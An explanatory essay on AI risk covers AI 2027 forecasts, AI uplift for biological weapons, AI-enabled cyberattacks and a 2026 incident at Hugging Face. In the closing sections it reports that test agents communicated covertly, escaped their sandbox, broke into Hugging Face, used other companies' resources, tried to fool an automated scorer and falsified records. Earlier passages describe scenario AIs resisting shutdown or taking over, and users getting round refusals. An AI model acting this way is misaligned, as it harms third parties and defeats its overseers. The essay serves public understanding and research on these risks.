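Much of the evidence on recursive self-improvement concerns coding, and estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies vary widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) collected several of these estimates in August. Anthropic employees surveyed in April gave an average estimate of 4 times. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo settled on 2 times.

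He then made a simple projection, assuming that the gain from AI, meaning the speedup minus one, doubles every five months, and that a company could do without human programmers once the speedup reached 20. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the date in the spring of 2028. Starting from METR's lowest figure, a gain of 0.04, would take almost nine doublings and move the date to the spring of 2030. A very large disagreement about the current gain therefore changes the projected date by only two years, as long as the doubling continues.

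The doubling time is less certain because it rests partly on Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. But the earlier figure was a median among especially heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the later one was a different kind of average. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, accepts that employees probably overestimate the benefit, but argues that this would distort the trend only if the bias were growing.

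Coding is also only part of research, as the modest multiplier for Agent-3 illustrates. Another part is choosing which experiments to run. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggesting that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is about as good at this choice as human experts. Those results apply to tasks whose answers can be checked, but many important research choices can't be checked until months later.

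Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in the overall speed of AI research attributable to AI. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) described a newer estimate by METR that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this makes AI responsible for a speedup of about 1.7 times. That is compatible with Anthropic's finding because it is less than a doubling.

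Neither describes an intelligence explosion, which requires the speedup itself to keep growing. A company could stay at 1.7 times its old speed for years if each improvement became harder to find, as Thorstad expects. In AI 2027 the speedup grows from 4x to 50x in six months, and nobody has measured anything like that in a real company.

### The authors' own grades

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 predictions for 2025, in detail that few forecasters match. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress was running at 58–66% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, so the grade depends somewhat on the method. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, had risen more slowly than predicted. The paper calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the leap from automated coding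 to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, or a year or so later if growth in computing power slowed.

By August the grade had improved to 70–90%. The group thought its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate, but not its section on the middle of the year. In the story, China's leadership merges the country's AI projects and commits itself fully to the race, and the group saw no sign that this had happened. The story was about right on the technical gap, putting Chinese models six months behind when they were roughly seven months behind. Its least accurate numerical prediction was how much the public would care about AI. The story also had OpenBrain secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by this point. The group judged that OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet deserve that rating because they were not secure against AI agents.

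The dates have moved both earlier and later. In the table, an "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI so useful for research that a company would choose AI alone over the best human researchers without AI.

| Date | Pace compared with AI 2027 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2027 the likeliest single year for AGI, with medians somewhat later |
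| Early 2026 | 58–66% | Full automation of coding in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | – | Automated coder by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | 70–90% | Even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Five months ahead, on speedup from AI alone | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 (all authors) |

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced that Kokotajlo had brought his date for the automated coder forward from late 2029. The change in November was more abrupt. In August, the speedup from AI had been one of the measures well behind the scenario, and three months later it was five months ahead. METR's new estimate probably explains more of that shift than three months of progress does, and the low end of METR's range would give a very different result. The authors published quickly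 because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their modeling might contain errors. Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, though governments and companies were discussing a slowdown by then.

### Critics on timing

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal criticized the mathematics behind the original dates. The model measured AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, meaning the time a skilled person would need to do them. In one version, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, and the curve reaches tasks of infinite length. Such a curve gives an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start.

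The forecasters revised the model the following month, which moved their median back by a year and a half. In August 2026 they wrote that relying on task lengths had "huge weaknesses", and they now combine task lengths with projections from coding speed and company revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the forecasters chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously toward values that fitted their existing views, and Lifland saw results from a simplified version before settling on his own inputs.

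Other critics doubt that any such model captures how slowly the world changes. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which draws on a Guardian article, quotes Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report. He said that a scenario like AI 2027 would require AI to have many more practical skills, and that people were starting to see the enormous inertia of the real world. AI 2027's authors were pushing their dates back at the time and have since moved them earlier. Murray's point about inertia still holds, because a superhuman AI researcher inside one company is a long way from a transformed society.

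### Factories and robots

AI 2027 is least convincing on physical production. American factories build about a million cars a month. The scenario supposes that converting a tenth of these factories might yield 100,000 robots a month, and has production reach a million a month before the end of 2028. It admits that no industry has converted so quickly. It cites the Second World War, when car factories switched to planes and tanks, and argues that superintelligent managers would be faster still, guiding each worker by phone and tracking every part.

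If robots arrive more slowly than AI 2027 predicts, the disaster comes later, but people may already have lost control. The scenario puts humanity's last plausible chance to keep control in December 2027, before most of the new factories exist, and by then Agent-5 has won its influence through advice. But AI 2027 also says that people could probably still "pull the plug" at that point if Agent-5 attempted an open coup. An AI that needs people to run power stations and chip factories cannot kill them and keep running, and the longer it depends on their labor, the more time they have to find out what it is doing.

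AI 2027 gives more weight to bottlenecks in AI research than critics sometimes suggest. In the scenario, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times faster than people, but most of their effort is wasted for lack of computing power to run experiments. In August 2026 the group behind the scenario also began to account for the time it takes to train a new model, which made very fast progress less likely in its forecasts.

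### Fiction as argument

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of AI hype, called AI 2027 a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro. The scenario's detail is a real problem. It makes the story more vivid and easier to believe, but each added detail lowers the chance that the whole story is true, just as each added premise does in Carlsmith's calculation.

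Lifland accepts the trade-off between detail and plausibility. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that working through a specific course of events is useful even if that course is unlikely. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played out the events, and took comments from more than 100 people. They say that writing a concrete scenario made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed, and that it lets others check later who was right.

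The authors have graded predictions in AI 2027 about things like computing power, coding and revenue, which they forecast mainly by extending trends. This is a real check, but it covers the less controversial part of the scenario. No grade yet bears on whether an Agent-4 would turn against its makers, or whether a committee would keep using it.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their scenario on different grounds. Their book says that Sable's story is not a prediction and that a real takeover would go differently. They compare this to chess, where a beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict a single move. The comparison works if an AI is already that much stronger than all of humanity and wants something incompatible with human survival. Both claims are in dispute, and Sable's story illustrates them without giving independent evidence for either.

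AI 2027 invited others to write competing scenarios, which help show which details matter. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals that are only a month behind, a setup it considers closer to the situation at the start of 2026. It also questions whether Agent-4 would let OpenBrain shut it down, as it does in AI 2027's slowdown ending. If Agent-4 would not, a vote to stop might come too late to help.

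## A pandemic made with AI help

In both AI 2027 and the story of Sable, an AI uses disease against people for its own reasons. A pandemic could also begin with an AI that does what its user asks. In this scenario, a person or small group wants to spread a dangerous disease but doesn't know how to make one, and the AI provides the missing knowledge.

Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that few people want to kill strangers in large numbers, and few could make a biological weapon. The two groups hardly overlap, because scientific training takes years of discipline and usually leaves people with a career to lose. He worries that an AI system that could guide anyone through the work would remove that protection.

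### What an attacker would have to do

An attacker has to want mass death, choose or design a pathogen, obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, and release the pathogen in a way that starts an outbreak. AI help with one stage may change little if another stage still stops the attacker.

AI is most obviously useful for design, which is largely reading and reasoning. A chatbot can gather scattered research and explain it to someone who could not follow it alone. It is less useful for obtaining materials, because it cannot provide a laboratory and suppliers can refuse orders. It can suggest why an experiment failed, but someone still has to repeat the experiment correctly. It might also help plan a release, though planning can't guarantee that the pathogen will spread. AI probably does little to create the intent to cause harm, and conversations with a monitored chatbot may expose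 that intent.

"Uplift" is researchers' term for how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools, such as a search engine. It differs between novices and experts, and between reproducing a known pathogen and making a new one. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which draws on a Guardian article, reports that novices would most likely attempt pathogens and toxins that already exist. The experts it cites see a more immediate risk in organizations that already have laboratories and trained staff. Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and security at King's College London, said that AI amplifies the expertise such organizations already have instead of replacing it.

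The cases that Anthropic made public in September 2026 fit her description. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development. Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* reports five cases, all involving researchers outside the United States. In one, researchers were planning experiments to help a dangerous bird flu virus adapt to mammals. Some users found ways around the restrictions after Anthropic's system refused them, which looks suspicious. But legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the cases do not establish that anyone was building a weapon.

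### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic each set two thresholds for biological risk, one for basic help and one for more advanced help. The definitions below come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the notes *CB Threat Models*, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to Anthropic's policy.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible |
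|---|---|---|
| OpenAI "High" | Novices with a basic technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI "Critical" | Experts, or nobody if the system does all the work | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or making a regulated or new one without human intervention |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and then using, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
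| Anthropic CB-2 | Teams without world-leading specialists | Developing new weapons from start to finish, with the model in place of the specialists |

OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model that reaches "High". For "Critical", it promises to halt development until it has worked out sufficient safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025, OpenAI executives expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach "High". The following month, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as "High", although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

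Anthropic applied its lower threshold with similar caution. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out dangerous uplift and released the model with stronger safeguards. By autumn 2026, Anthropic treated several models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help with known weapons, according to an outside review by MCNAIR. The open question for new Anthropic models is therefore whether they reach CB-2.

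Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, does not. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's account of a test in which experts used the model on two research problems, one involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the experts would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model. The equivalent estimate for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new or which details mattered.

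thezvi agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed it. The threshold has also moved. It used to describe help for expert-backed teams with moderate resources, and in version 3.3 of its policy Anthropic raised the requirement to replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording is more precise, but a model that greatly speeds up a competent team might fall short of it. MCNAIR asked for more tests with human participants and for independent risk assessments, since at present the company that wants to sell the model also decides whether it has crossed the line.

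### A trial with 153 novices

Nobody can ethically test whether AI helps people make a weapon, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether it helps with similar work on a harmless virus. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in laboratory technique.

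The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

AI may still have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 17. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people finished, they combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, a large benefit.

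### What the trial rules out

The two groups' completion rates were close, but there were only nine successes in total, so the true effect could be quite different. For the three main tasks together, the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial is strong evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists. When Hong and colleagues planned it, they assumed that 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group would finish. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 27% and 12%. Both groups did much worse than predicted. But a trial this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time.

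Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in some relevant areas. The trial used models from the same period, including Claude Opus 4. A doubling is well within the trial's interval for these tasks, but a tripling is just outside it.

Even doubling the success rate might matter less than a change in how many people try. If one attempt in a thousand would succeed without AI, raising that to two in a thousand would double the expected number of successes, but so would twice as many people trying. The trial could not measure such a change because the researchers recruited and paid the participants. It did find that people with AI were more likely to start the tasks, which may be a sign that AI makes such work less daunting.

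The trial was easier than a real attack because the participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. It was also harder, because they worked only four hours a day and could not study at home, while a determined attacker could take much longer.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design. Such a modest result would have been of little use to anyone trying to promote fear of AI-made weapons.

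### High scores and bad advice

The same generation of models did very well on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult written questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. When the test was published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties. Almost everyone in the trial's AI group failed to complete the sequence, even though they could use o3.

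Hong and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions, which therefore already contain the right technical terms and the relevant facts. A novice in a laboratory has to come up with the questions, may not know which facts are relevant, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text does not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists the Virology Capabilities Test among the company's checks for CB-1. A high score on the test is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a novice could do the work.

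Bad advice from the models is the other part of the explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026), from researchers at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND, analyzed the participants' conversations and notebooks. One step needed only a computer, and participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this right, but the new analysis found that many of them had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them completed the task.

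In the original count, 12 of 56 participants succeeded, which suggested that hands-on work was the main obstacle. Counting only the 29 who chose correctly, the success rate is 12 out of 29, or 41%, which makes that obstacle look much smaller. But those 29 may also have been the most careful participants, so the others might not have done as well even with perfect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the others would have failed later anyway.

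They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and handle badly worded questions much better. This makes a future trial more likely to find greater uplift, but it does not replace such a trial. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so the only direct measurement is of systems more than a year old.

### Skill, materials and the advantage of attacking

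Skeptics mainly point to "tacit knowledge", the skills and judgment that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Brendan Walker-Munro, a security researcher at Southern Cross University in Australia, said that someone who has a method may still be unable to carry it out, according to Zaobao. An attacker would also need equipment and materials worth tens of thousands of dollars.

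In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They argue that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They believe the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, which American universities teach to huge numbers of students.

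The trial's results partly support each side. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which surprised the researchers and supports Jia and colleagues. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, even with the laboratory and materials provided. Basic skills may be easy to learn one at a time but hard to combine in a long project where any mistake can ruin the result.

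Another objection is that much of the information is already public, so a chatbot adds only convenience. The trial partly supports this too, because people with ordinary internet access did about as well as people with AI. But convenience matters more as models get better at finding and correcting a particular person's mistakes, which published information can't do.

Controls on materials do not depend on what an attacker knows. Companies that make DNA to order can check customers and refuse dangerous sequences. Biosecurity experts praised new American rules for such orders, with reservations, according to a report in Science listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Quite a few scientists think existing measures are sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). But in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND's researchers warn that no single safeguard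 can stop every attempt, and recommend combining limits on access, checks on materials, detection of misuse and deterrence.

There is also little evidence from real attacks. Digi24 reports that police in India investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others used chatbots to look up information about the poison ricin, but it is unclear whether the answers helped them. Ricin also cannot spread from person to person. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself. An absence of attacks is only mildly reassuring, though, because a single successful one could kill millions of people.

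Those who are worried add that biology favors the attacker. Amodei argues that a contagious disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop vaccines and treatments, and get them to huge numbers of people. AI can help defenders too. The British government is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, according to Hindustan Times. But a vaccine designed faster with AI still has to be manufactured and distributed. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological risks "may soon follow" those that AI has already created in computer security, and he proposes remedies that include mandatory outside testing.

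### Why published weights matter

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Anthropic sells the model behind Mythos 5.2 to the public as Fable 5.2, with filters that redirect most biology research requests to an older model. Organizations must apply for the version with looser limits, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

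These protections can fail. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Still, Anthropic could correct the fault once it found it.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. People can run those copies without the developer's filters, or train them further until they stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot see what people ask the model or cut off their access.

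Open weights also speed up the spread of dangerous abilities. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and in 2026 Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. If published models stay that close, safeguards on hosted models will only delay access to dangerous help. The delay is still worth having if governments use it to improve controls on materials and prepare for outbreaks.

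The trial's participants used models without safety filters, so their situation was close to that of someone with an equally capable open-weight model, and nearly all of them still failed. This suggests that publishing a model as capable as those of mid-2025 would not have enabled most people to cause a pandemic. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of publishing a model that replaces expert judgment. Anyone deciding whether to publish a model also has to allow for everything people will later learn to do with it.

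According to Zaobao, David Kainer, a computational biologist at the University of Queensland, said that strict safeguards can obstruct useful work because harmful and ordinary research often look alike. Open weights let scientists study a disease without asking an AI company's permission. Rules that cover only the largest models would also miss some biological tools, which are much smaller than frontier models. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialized models to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked.

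Whether or not the misuse argument is correct, rules based on it can favor companies that sell access to hosted models over those that publish weights. This became a central complaint about California's SB 1047.

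## Cyberattacks by people using AI and by agents acting without orders

An AI system can do much more of a cyberattack by itself than of a biological attack, because hacking requires little more than a computer, while making a biological weapon takes a laboratory and hands-on skill. Criminals or states could use AI to attack banks, hospitals or power grids. AI agents could also break into systems that nobody told them to attack while doing some other job. Both kinds of attack have already happened, but neither has caused a catastrophe so far.

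### From break-in to catastrophe

Companies regularly recover from break-ins. To be catastrophic, a cyberattack would have to hit a huge number of targets before their owners could install fixes, spread between victims through the software and suppliers they share, and cause damage that took so long to repair that people ran short of electricity, cash, hospital care or other essentials.

The NotPetya attack of 2017 came closer to catastrophe than most cyberattacks. Russian military hackers hid a destructive program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world within hours. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, about a tenth of the financial threshold for catastrophe in the MIT survey. Repairs were fairly quick, though. The shipping company Maersk, one of the worst-hit companies, rebuilt its network in about ten days.

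AI makes attacks cheaper and faster, which increases the number of targets and leaves less time to protect them. It has less effect on how far an attack spreads, because that depends largely on how the victims' systems are connected. Repair still relies heavily on a limited supply of specialists.

### Attacks by criminals and states

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organizations, including banks and government agencies. The hackers broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made only a few decisions in each attack. It based this estimate on its own records, which outsiders could not examine. The hackers still had to check Claude's results, because some of the passwords it reported did not work.

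A year later, some hacking seemed to need even less human involvement. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that Google's researchers found on an exposed server. When a software maker published a fix, the system worked out which flaw the fix repaired and attacked computers that had not yet installed it. According to Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, the operator seemed mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, so critical infrastructure does not appear to have been the main target. Google's researchers also found that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed, which makes them easier for defenders to notice.

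Low cost may matter more than full automation, because when break-ins are cheap, criminals no longer have to choose victims carefully. Harrison Dupré's *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (2026) reports that one criminal used a swarm of agents against more than 100 companies. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) appears to describe the same campaign. It reports that the campaign targeted over 1,200 websites and that some successful break-ins cost roughly $50.

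Some attacks have reached the sectors that people worry about most. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, an AI hacking tool that had helped intruders gain high-level access to company networks in under three hours. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Firms Turn Down Work As Breeches Jump 100%* (2026) reports that attackers had used it in finance and healthcare, among other industries, and that the FBI also identified attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the data of about 67,000 customers. According to The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026), ARTEX was also used in an October attack on the software company ConnectWise, after which the attackers tried to log in to more than 2,250 connected customer accounts. One break-in can spread this way, but stolen data and attempted logins are much less serious than a blackout.

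One condition, slow repair, got noticeably worse in the autumn of 2026. Most of the 16 security, technology and insurance firms surveyed by Reuters reported a sharp rise in break-ins in October, with many reporting increases of 30% to 100%. On October 29 alone, the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). If many companies need help at once, each waits longer, even if no attack is very sophisticated.

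The survey is weaker evidence that AI caused the rise. Sophos and Huntress saw no increase from the previous October, and Rapid7's total rose by 41% while its number of severe incidents stayed level. Hackers stole about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, but The Business Times doesn't explain what part AI played. Many of the firms surveyed sell protection against hackers, so they benefit when customers fear being hacked.

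### A test with 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures hacking ability more directly. It built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, from initial reconnaissance to full control. In its April 2026 tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 in 2 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished and completed an average of 16 steps.

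A success rate of 3 in 10 would be enough for an attacker who could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance, ten attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. But a real company would probably notice the early failures and block the intruder. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the noisiness that Google's researchers observed would not have hurt a model's chances in this test. Against an alert company, setting off alarms could make the attack fail. The results are better evidence about small organizations with weak security than about a well-guarded bank.

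### The defenders' gains

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws in their own software before criminals do. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected companies access to Mythos for this purpose, and the model reportedly found thousands of serious flaws in its early stages, according to The Blaze. The Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'* reports that Google sells a service that uses AI to find flaws and repair some of them automatically. These are the companies' claims about their own products, and finding a flaw helps defenders only after someone fixes it and the affected computers receive the fix.

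Getting fixes installed is harder now that attackers can quickly learn from them. In August 2026, attackers hit hundreds of organizations through flaws in the PaperCut printing software four days after the flaws became public, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026). In October, researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and European governments took websites offline. When fixes came out, people published hundreds of demonstrations of how to exploit the flaws. These demonstrations didn't work and were probably made with AI, but defenders had to waste time checking them.

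In the long run, fixing old flaws should favor defenders, because each fix protects everyone who installs it. Until then, the advantage goes to whoever acts faster. *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for its cloud passwords, and that related attacks obtained cloud passwords at two other companies. The danger is greatest for organizations that can't update quickly, which may well include hospitals with old equipment.

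### What OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face

The best-documented attack of 2026 happened without a criminal behind it. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent had to use one particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret code, called a flag.

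OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone without internet access. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages through a shared software service (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

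Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, and they could have submitted them for perfect scores. But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that OpenAI would use an automated scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent the next few days trying to fool it.

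Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, since Hugging Face might hold records of earlier test runs. OpenAI's technical report says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test. The investigators' explanation is more convincing because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. But the investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, and they could not rule out that the model had made mistakes or misled them.

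The agents found working Hugging Face passwords on the internet on July 10 and were running commands on its servers the next day. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. OpenAI reports that they ran commands on 41 servers, took passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but it never reached the live product. They also used accounts and computing resources belonging to customers of two other companies.

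The attack did not hurt anyone, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things," according to Fortune (2026). It was finding out what it could do, and was fairly cautious about it. That is reassuring about the agents' intentions, but an attacker with the same access who did want to break things would have been well placed to do so.

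OpenAI did not stop the attack. Early on July 12, many of the most active agents shut down, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until July 20. By then, agents had also gained control of some of OpenAI's own research systems.

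### Misalignment or a badly run test

The case for negligence is strong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Agents began leaving one another messages in May, and later that month an internal team noticed some of this activity, as well as forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an earlier round of the same test, but they decided they did not need to stop it. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the shared software service. It took the service offline, made some repairs and resumed testing two days later, and the agents had a new message board within about a day.

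The test also gave the agents a reason to cheat. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. After the incident, OpenAI found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure during the test when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The company's preliminary result suggests that the setting mattered a great deal.

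A badly run test explains why the agents could get out and why they were tempted to, but it does not fully explain why they went ahead. Their instructions were to use only the intended flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in. A passage quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* shows that at least one refused after concluding that another agent's work was malicious. OpenAI had not intended any of this, so it was misalignment in the ordinary sense. OpenAI itself describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

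The misalignment probably arose because training rewarded cheating. One agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program, but it found a way to copy the program and was rewarded for the result. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common as training went on, as did probing computer systems that the agents weren't supposed to touch. The boat in Carlsmith's example learned to drive in circles in much the same way.

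It is harder to tell whether the incident supports the larger fear of AI systems seizing power. Some agents helped the group by volunteering for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. Agents also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records the investigators examined. But they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and the investigators saw no sign in the agents' reasoning of an attempt to deceive people. One of the main organizers lost interest in Hugging Face once it seemed unlikely to help with the test. This behavior looks much more like fanatical cheating than a plan to gain lasting power.

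In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators nevertheless called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. The agents' limited aims are only partly reassuring, because the investigation did not cover whether they would have done worse under other circumstances. It also did not cover how the behavior arose in training, and the investigators could not run the internal model themselves. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to rerun the models and search their training data. Removing parts of that data to see whether the behavior disappears would also help.

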